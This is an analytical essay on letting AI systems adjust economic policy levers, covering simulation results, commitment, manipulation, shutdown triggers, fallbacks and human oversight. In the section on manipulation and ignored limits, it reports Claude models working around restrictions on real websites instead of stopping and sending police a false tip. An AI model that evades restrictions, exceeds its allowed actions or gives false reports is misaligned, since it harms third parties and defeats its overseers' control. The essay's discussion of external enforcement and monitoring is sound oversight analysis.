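Researchers have gone much further in simulations. In the AI Economist, published in 2020 by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, four simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while another AI system set their income tax rates. All of them learned by trial and error. The AI's tax rates scored 16 percent higher than those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives rates from the spread of incomes and from how much less people earn when taxes rise. The score multiplied equality by productivity. The workers also learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

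A year later, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer applied the same kind of learning to interest rates in a paper for Germany's central bank. They fitted a model economy to American data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a system to set rates in it. The best rules reduced the central bank's loss, a measure of how far inflation and output are from their targets, by more than 43 percent. But this result assumes that the economy would have behaved the same way under a different rule, an assumption Lucas warned against. The data also end just before the financial crisis.

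Newer experiments use language models, which can simulate households as well as the government. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Each household was a language model that decided how much to work and spend, and reviewed its past choices every quarter. Another language model, TaxAgent, adjusted the tax rate for each income bracket based on how households and the economy had responded. The revenue went back to households in equal shares. The paper compared this system with the Saez formula, the US federal income tax and no tax.

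| Period | Score for equality times average wealth |
|---|---|
| Months 0–40 | TaxAgent about level with the Saez formula and the US tax |
| Months 40–80 | TaxAgent pulls ahead |
| Months 80–120 | TaxAgent stays ahead |

The economy without taxes came last throughout. TaxAgent also came first when Wang and colleagues ran it on a different language model. Inflation was about 8 percent under TaxAgent, and the Saez formula controlled it better, but the score doesn't include inflation.

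The score contains a value judgment too. A country with an equality index of 0.60 and average wealth of $100,000 scores the same as one with an index of 0.75 and average wealth of $80,000, so multiplying the two numbers treats that gain in equality as worth a one-fifth fall in average wealth. Many voters would give more weight to equality or to wealth than this, and getting better at maximizing the score can't resolve that disagreement.

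Unemployment was also oddly high in the economy without taxes, at above 10 percent compared with 2 to 5 percent in the others. The gap may reflect how the simulation links household spending to wages and jobs, in which case any system that redistributed income would have looked good. Wang and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that their simulation is realistic.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulated a larger population of up to 100 workers, with backgrounds drawn from US census statistics. Their tax setter also improved on the Saez formula. For monetary policy, Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair had language models play the members of the Fed's interest-rate committee at its July 2025 meeting. This tested how well AI can imitate officials, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would set better rates.

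Simulations can expose faults in a policy before a real government loses money to them. For example, the simulated workers in the AI Economist found a way to avoid tax. A designer can also run the same slump a thousand times with small changes. But a simulation can't show that real people would respond as simulated ones do. Language models learned from text that people wrote under existing tax systems, so their reactions to a constantly changing tax schedule are largely guesswork. If the same model plays both the government and its citizens, the citizens may also be unusually easy for the government to predict. A strong result in a simulation therefore justifies little more than a small trial.

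### Whether a model can keep a promise

The main argument against letting a learned model control a policy lever is that people can't rely on it as they can on a published formula. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them. Extended Benefits meets that standard, so Acosta and colleagues could check whether each state had followed it. Outsiders can't do this with a model that the government keeps retraining, because the rule in June may differ from the rule in January. Switching to a supplier's newer model also changes the rule, even without a vote by legislators. TaxAgent, for example, ran on a September 2024 version of the Qwen language model and might set different tax rates on this year's version.

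A more capable policymaker doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. In the patent example, a well-meaning official cancels the patent once the drug exists. An AI system built to maximize the public's gain would do the same, probably faster and more reliably. Firms would expect this and develop no new drugs.

The best reply is that a government can freeze the model, have outsiders audit it, and confine its decisions to a fixed band. Most of the commitment comes from the band. Suppose the government promises a drug company by law a profit of $80 million, before subtracting $60 million in development costs, and lets an AI system vary the length of the patent enough to change this profit by up to 20 percent. The company gets at least $64 million, so it develops the drug even if it expects the worst. With a band of 30 percent, it might get only $56 million, so it would have to guess what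 the model will do. Freezing the model makes the guess easier but isn't enough by itself, because a frozen model could be predictable and still cancel every patent.

A frozen model may be more predictable than human discretion, because the members of a central bank committee change their minds and eventually leave. This is a reason to prefer AI to officials for adjustments inside the band, but not to a formula that already works well.

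If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 simulated slumps, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would make a serious mistake in fewer than one in a thousand slumps of the same kind. That result doesn't cover a new kind of slump, such as the one in 2020. A formula can also fail in a new kind of slump, but people can work out beforehand what it will do, as the bad fit of the curve in the aid example showed. With a large model, they usually have to run it to find out.

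A frozen model, however, gets out of date. Catalini and colleagues describe keeping AI in line with people's intentions as continuing maintenance, which is hard to combine with a promise to change nothing. As a compromise, the government could update the model only on fixed dates and with long notice. Before each update, it could publish what the old and new versions would have paid in each month of the past twenty years. If the two differed by more than a set amount, the legislature would have to approve the change.

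In many cases it may be simpler to use AI to design a formula and then put it into law. In 2021 Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce trained an AI system to choose pandemic restrictions and subsidies for simulated American states, but allowed it only simple formulas whose weights people could read. The formulas still did better in the simulation than the policies governments actually followed. A law could state such a formula in a few lines, and people could apply it without the AI system.

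Existing law deals poorly with models that change. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. The act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, cover software that grants or withdraws public benefits, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention setting interest rates or national payments.

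### Manipulation and ignored limits

People will try to influence any system that hands out money. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine and set the prices. Employees talked Claude into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a later version, with a second AI agent acting as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At The Wall Street Journal's offices, however, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

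Models have improved greatly since then, but the rewards for manipulating a government's system would also be far larger. If a model judges the economy from news reports and company statements, every lobby has a reason to write text that will influence it. Restricting the model to official statistics removes most of this risk, but also much of its advantage over a formula. Outsiders need the model to be published so they can check it, but publication also lets them search in private for inputs that produce the result they want. People can game a published formula too, as firms do when they wait for a tax credit to start, but officials can more easily see its weak points.

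An AI system may also exceed the limits set for it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

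The band is therefore safe only if something other than the AI enforces it. Instructing the AI to stay between $20 billion and $30 billion isn't enough, because it might not follow the instruction. A separate, very simple program in the payment system can enforce the band by rejecting any amount outside it, provided the AI can't edit the program. This is easy to set up for a single monthly number but much harder for an agent that chooses among many actions, because somebody has to think of each forbidden action in advance.

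### Many agencies with one model

If ten agencies each use a different model, each model has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a downturn, and their mistakes are unrelated, it is almost impossible for all ten to be wrong at once. If all ten use the same model, they have a 5 percent chance of all being wrong together. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but when a shared model is wrong, no agency is left to notice the problem or make up for it.

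Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has warned that banks using similar AI trained on similar data will tend to see the same risks, buy the same assets and sell them at the same time. A supervisor that relies on a similar system is likely to miss the same dangers as the banks. Danielsson considers AI much better suited to routine supervision of individual banks, where data are plentiful and mistakes are small, than to preventing crises, which are rare and differ from one another. He also points out that a supervisor has to watch the whole financial system, while someone who wants to exploit it needs to find only one gap.

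Using a second AI system to check the first helps less than it seems to, because systems that learned from much the same data can miss the same faults. Suppose each system misses 10 percent of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. If both are unable to detect the same 8 percent of faults, together they miss slightly more than 8 percent. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks create false confidence.

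One shared model is cheaper to audit than ten separate ones, and it makes the agencies' actions less likely to conflict. A reasonable compromise would be to let agencies share a model for routine work but require whoever checks a major lever to use a different method, which could be as basic as the published formula.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing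 diseases. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that they are safer. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people should stay in charge of many other decisions even if AI would decide better.

Critics fear this could lead, step by step, to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Five days after the Axios report, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according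 to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Amodei called the account of his views absurd, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which would be wrong even if autocrats decided faster. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

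The comparison with cars is weak for most economic levers. Cars drive billions of miles a year, so researchers can count crashes and compare crash rates. The United States has had only six recessions since 1976, far too few to show that an AI system handles them better than officials do. People also agree that crashes are bad, but they disagree about how much inflation to accept in exchange for more jobs. The comparison works better for decisions such as routine visa approvals, which are numerous and which officials can check against later events.

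Amodei's distinction is more useful. Adjusting a payment within 20 percent of a legal formula is a task, and deciding how to weigh jobs against inflation is governing. But AI can move from tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. If officials approve whatever the model recommends, the model is in effect making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took this view of credit scores that banks draw on strongly. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics. Catalini and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Junior staff learn to judge analyses by doing many themselves, so an agency that gives all its routine analysis to AI may, a decade later, have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.

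## Returning control to people

An agency that has handed its routine analysis to an AI system may not be able to take the work back at short notice. A law that lets such a system change a policy setting should therefore specify in advance when the system must stop, what happens to the setting then, and who takes over.

### When to stop

In the earlier example, a formula sets the household payment at $25 billion a month, and an AI system may adjust it by up to 20 percent. The law could suspend the AI's authority whenever any of the conditions below holds. The thresholds are invented.

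| Condition | Possible threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside past experience | Unemployment rises more in one month than in any month of the training data | A familiar number can have a new cause |
| Growing forecast errors | A running total of errors passes a set level | The errors have to happen first |
| Disagreement between independent measures | The household survey and benefit claims imply payments more than 20 percent apart | Both measures can share a fault |
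| Missing data | No unemployment rate for the month | Wrong data can still arrive on time |
| Ceiling on spending or duration | The AI's departures from the formula total $30 billion in a year | A real emergency reaches the ceiling soonest |
| Surge of appeals | Appeals double, or tribunals reverse more than one decision in ten | People who never got a notice don't appeal |
| Expiry date | The AI's authority lapses after two years unless legislators renew it | It ignores how well the system is working |

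The first condition would have worked at once in April 2020, when US unemployment rose far more than in any earlier month since the series began in 1948. It would have been less reliable for Britain's pension formula in 2021, because earnings growth of 8.3 percent would have been ordinary in the 1980s and only its cause, workers returning from furlough, was new.

When a ceiling or an expiry date is reached, the AI's authority should end but the payment should continue. Ending the payment itself is dangerous. The $600 weekly unemployment supplement of 2020, for example, stopped on a fixed date while unemployment was still above 10 percent.

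The number of appeals can understate the number of mistakes, as it did in Michigan, where some notices went to old addresses. The share of appeals that succeed is a better signal. When the fault is legal, a single case can be enough to justify a pause. Australia could have ended Robodebt well before 2019 if it had paused all similar debts when a tribunal first ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt.

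### A detector for growing errors

Forecasts are always somewhat wrong, so officials need a way to distinguish ordinary noise from a model that has stopped working. The cumulative sum, a quality-control method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up errors that point the same way:

S = max(0, previous S + error − k).

The error is the actual figure minus the forecast, divided by the usual size of such errors (their standard deviation). The constant k is an allowance for noise, and S can't fall below zero, so a good year can't offset later errors. Suppose an AI system's unemployment forecasts are usually off by 0.2 points, k is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when S reaches 4.

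| Month | Forecast | Actual | Standardized error | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5% | 4.6% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 4.6% | 5.0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3 | 4, so the alarm sounds |

With an alarm level of 1.5, officials would have received their warning a month earlier, but also many more false alarms. The next table assumes that a sound model's errors are independent from month to month and normally distributed. The last column is for a model whose forecasts become too low by one standard deviation on average.

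| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Under 2 years | 3 to 4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |

In practice false alarms would be more common than this, because forecast errors tend to persist for several months. The sum also catches only forecasts that are too low. Catching forecasts that are too high requires a second sum with the signs reversed, which doubles the false alarms. If a law had seven separate alarms, each giving a false alarm once in 28 years, the system would be stopped needlessly about every four years. That is tolerable, and a low alarm level makes sense, if the arrangement that replaces the AI works nearly as well.

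Officials can also watch the mix of decisions instead of waiting for proven harm. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank Santander, simulated a system that chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and another compared the whole mix with the expected one. At similar false-alarm rates, the second monitor typically gave 65 steps of warning before a violation, compared with 12 for the first. The simulation was designed so that the mix changed before prohibited actions increased, so the size of the advantage means little.

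A benefits office could apply the same idea by tracking the shares of claims it approves, refuses and passes to staff. This would miss a fault that made the office refuse the wrong people without changing the share of claims it refused.

Checking each part of a system separately isn't enough either. In the same paper's other simulation, 200 lending programs each passed its own fairness checks, but the gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

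### Whether an AI system can tell when to stop

An AI system that could recognize an unfamiliar situation and hand over control by itself would have little need for these alarms. Tests of this ability have been mostly discouraging. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify computer programs on programs with an unfamiliar structure. The models' accuracy fell by up to 16 percent, but methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored below 59 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods of predicting how well a model will perform on new kinds of data. They worked for some artificial changes to the data, such as deliberate corruption, but not for all real ones.

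Forecasting models can be overconfident when conditions are changing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three of them on highway traffic. When traffic was switching between free flow and congestion, one model's ranges, which should have contained 90 percent of actual speeds, contained only 55 percent. Traffic was going to move at either about 65 miles an hour or about 15, and the models predicted something in between. Ranges from a simple table of past speeds in similar conditions contained about 82 percent, though the table's average error over all conditions was much larger on one of the two data sets. An economy on the edge of a recession may pose a similar problem. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which tested models that estimate Singapore's current GDP growth, warns that they may understate uncertainty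 in a sudden shock such as COVID-19.

A newer model, Google's TimesFM-3, did better. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared it with older statistical methods on nine kinds of simulated data, one of which contained an abrupt break. On the data with the break, the model's ranges meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes contained 83 to 89 percent, and they were about half as wide as those of the older methods. Across all the tests, however, the share of outcomes within the model's ranges varied from 58 to 92 percent.

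Language models also differ widely in when they defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave Gemini, GPT and Qwen models the same medical evidence and let each one make a diagnosis, ask for another fact or pass the case to a doctor. In 137 of 200 cases, at least two of them chose differently. Qwen asked for more evidence half of the time even when it already had all of it. The version that could ask for facts avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made by a version that could only decide or abstain, but it also lost 43 of that version's 105 correct ones.

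Training can improve or weaken a model's ability to recognize which questions it should not answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining unanswerable questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger system. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model's score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics, but only from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

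Most of these tests used small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better. But a model's estimate of its own uncertainty is at best an additional warning, because when a model gets a situation wrong, that estimate may be wrong too.

### What the lever does next

When an alarm sounds, the lever needs a fallback setting. It can freeze at its last value, revert to a simple formula, or stop. For example, if the AI system set last month's payment at $28 billion, freezing would keep it at $28 billion. The best fallback depends on why the AI system has to stop.

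| Reason for stopping | Freeze | Revert to the formula | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's forecasts have gone wrong, but unemployment is unchanged | $28 billion, including any error the AI made | $25 billion | Nothing |
| The unemployment rate is missing | $28 billion | No result | Nothing |
| Unemployment jumps from 1 to 10 points above its base rate | $28 billion, far too little | $250 billion | Nothing |

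The law should therefore specify a fallback for each condition. Freezing suits a short gap in the data, such as the one in October 2025, but does more harm the longer it lasts. The formula suits most other cases, though legislators would have to decide beforehand whether they trust it in a slump as deep as the one in the last row.

Stopping never suits this payment, but it is usually the safest choice for a system that trades. If the software that buys and sells shares for a public pension fund stops for a week, the fund keeps the shares it already has and misses some trades. A faulty system that keeps going can do much more damage. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because its software kept sending orders by mistake. (Stopping has some risk even here, since a fund that is halfway through a set of linked trades may lose money if prices move.)

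Suppose a benefits system stops for a month. A family that lives on $2,000 a month in benefits, with $500 in savings and rent of $1,200, can't pay the rent and may lose its home before the missed payments arrive. A system that collects debts from the same family can stop with little harm, because the government can collect the money later if the debt is real. An agency can therefore need opposite fallbacks for two systems that use the same data. It should generally keep paying benefits and suspend debt collection, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud.

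### Taking over after years of watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the work. The machine handles normal conditions, so operators lose practice and become less skilled. They then have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than they needed before automation.

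The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed this pattern. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died. Stephen Casner and colleagues later tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but that they had become worse at the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the computer's help.

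Some automatic systems return control too late for a person to act. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, where a person could never react in time and the safeguards have to be built into the design. For decisions with serious consequences, they want a person to approve each action before it happens.

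Officials who take over a monthly payment have days or weeks to act, so loss of skill is a bigger problem for them than speed. But they would probably take over in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and impair their judgment, just when an AI system is also likely to face conditions it wasn't trained for. A formula that officials can apply without much judgment is useful for this reason too.

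### How well officials catch mistakes

Many governments rely on a person to check what the computer recommends. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, some ask officials to use their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and these overrides more often hurt Black defendants. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations doesn't reliably help, because it can increase people's trust in a wrong one.

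The best evidence on the other side comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, and the software showed them some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. They had evidently noticed danger that the displayed scores missed.

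Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The calls with the highest scores carried a label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a labeled case without an investigation. They investigated 66 percent of all labeled calls and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people hired later would do as well.

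Other experiments show that people both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) studied hiring and lending decisions by personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These professionals followed an AI system's advice equally often whether or not it was programmed to be fair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

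### Twenty reviewers and 10,000 cases

Even excellent reviewers can't help if they don't have enough time. Suppose 20 people have to check 10,000 automated decisions a day. Each person gets 500 cases, which leaves about 58 seconds per case in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the team can do 960 a day, less than a tenth of the total. Checking every decision properly would require 209 reviewers.

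AI can also speed up the checking. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that pointed to the relevant passages in debt collection files made reviewers 6.0 percent more accurate and over 25 percent faster in a simulated court. Cutting the time per case by a quarter would let the 20 reviewers check 1,280 cases a day, still only about 13 percent of the total.

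The agency then has to choose which cases the reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence. If the system sends them only the cases it is unsure about, they never see its confident mistakes. A random sample avoids this. Suppose a fault makes the system wrongly refuse 1 percent of all cases, or 100 people a day. A random sample of 960 of that day's cases would include about ten of them, enough to reveal the fault on the first day. The other 90 people would still depend on an appeal, so sampling helps officials decide when to stop a system but does not protect each person it affects.

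### Practice, staff and permission to stop

Walter (2023) recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch only 20 of 50 planted errors, the law shouldn't treat their approval as a safeguard.

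De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring staff competence before automation begins, then requiring regular practice and recertification. They haven't tested this, and Green cites research showing that people continue to defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the results. Practice is more promising for preserving the skills needed to take over. Twice a year, officials could turn off the AI and calculate and send the real monthly payment themselves. This would also test whether the fallback works before a recession. The exercises should include deciding what to do when two statistics conflict, since pilots lost that kind of thinking before they lost their manual skills.

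When a single decision controls a large sum, keeping people who can do the work costs relatively little. Twenty analysts at $150,000 a year each would cost $3 million, about 0.001 percent of the $300 billion a year that the payment distributes. An agency that decides thousands of cases a day would have to keep hundreds of people and lose much of the saving from automation, so it has more reason to invest in sampling and quick appeals.

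Staff also need to be able to act on what they find. A participant quoted in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) worried about caseworkers who use a decision-support tool called Avola. They officially have the final say, but they may be short of time, and agreeing with the tool is less work because disagreeing may require a written justification for colleagues to check. An agency can reduce this bias by sometimes requiring a written reason for agreeing too.

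However, overriding one case and stopping the whole system need different rules. People often reject correct advice, so letting officials override any case they choose could make decisions worse. The case for letting any trained official stop the system without penalty is stronger, provided that the fallback is safe. An unnecessary stop then makes payments slightly worse for a few days, while officials who fear punishment could let a serious fault continue for months.

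The EU's AI Act calls for some of this. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, high-risk systems under the Act should have competent overseers with real authority and, where relevant, limits that the system can't override. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for AI agents, which companies design to work largely without people.

### Rules for restarting

An alarm that has gone quiet is not sufficient reason to restart. Forecast errors usually shrink when the economy calms down, whether or not anyone has fixed the model. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want systems to lose authority immediately when there is a problem but regain it only with documented human approval, independent checks where the stakes are high, and a time limit. For the monthly payment, a restart could take four steps:

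1. Officials publish the cause of the failure and rerun the corrected system on the months in which it failed.
2. For three months the AI makes recommendations while the formula sets the payment, and officials compare the two.
3. The AI may then adjust the payment by up to 5 percent for six months.
4. An outside reviewer decides whether to restore the full 20 percent.

This takes at least nine months, which is acceptable only because payments continue under the formula throughout. The steps are also less suitable for rare events, because little can be learned from three quiet months about how the AI would handle the next crisis, so the first step matters more than the second.

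### Stopping a rule for political gain

Officials who can stop an automatic rule whenever they see a problem may find reasons to stop it before elections. Governments have suspended fiscal rules for weak reasons, and Swedish parties softened the pension brake in 2009 when it was about to cut pensions in an election year. This power could bring back the broken promises that Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to prevent.

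This danger is limited if stopping the AI system returns the payment to the legal formula, because a minister can then change it by at most $5 billion a month and can't choose the new amount. If the minister can set the payment after a stop, the supposed safety measure is ordinary discretion. The law could also require published reasons and let the stop lapse after 60 days unless an independent body confirms it. But a lapse could restart a faulty system, so it would be safer for an unconfirmed stop to trigger an outside review after 60 days while the formula continues to run.

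Officials may also have political reasons not to stop a system. Ending Robodebt after the first tribunal rulings, for example, would have meant giving up the promised savings and admitting a serious mistake. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen should therefore be able to trigger the fallback too. Green would involve outsiders earlier, requiring an agency to publish evidence that its human oversight works and to win public approval before it uses an algorithm.
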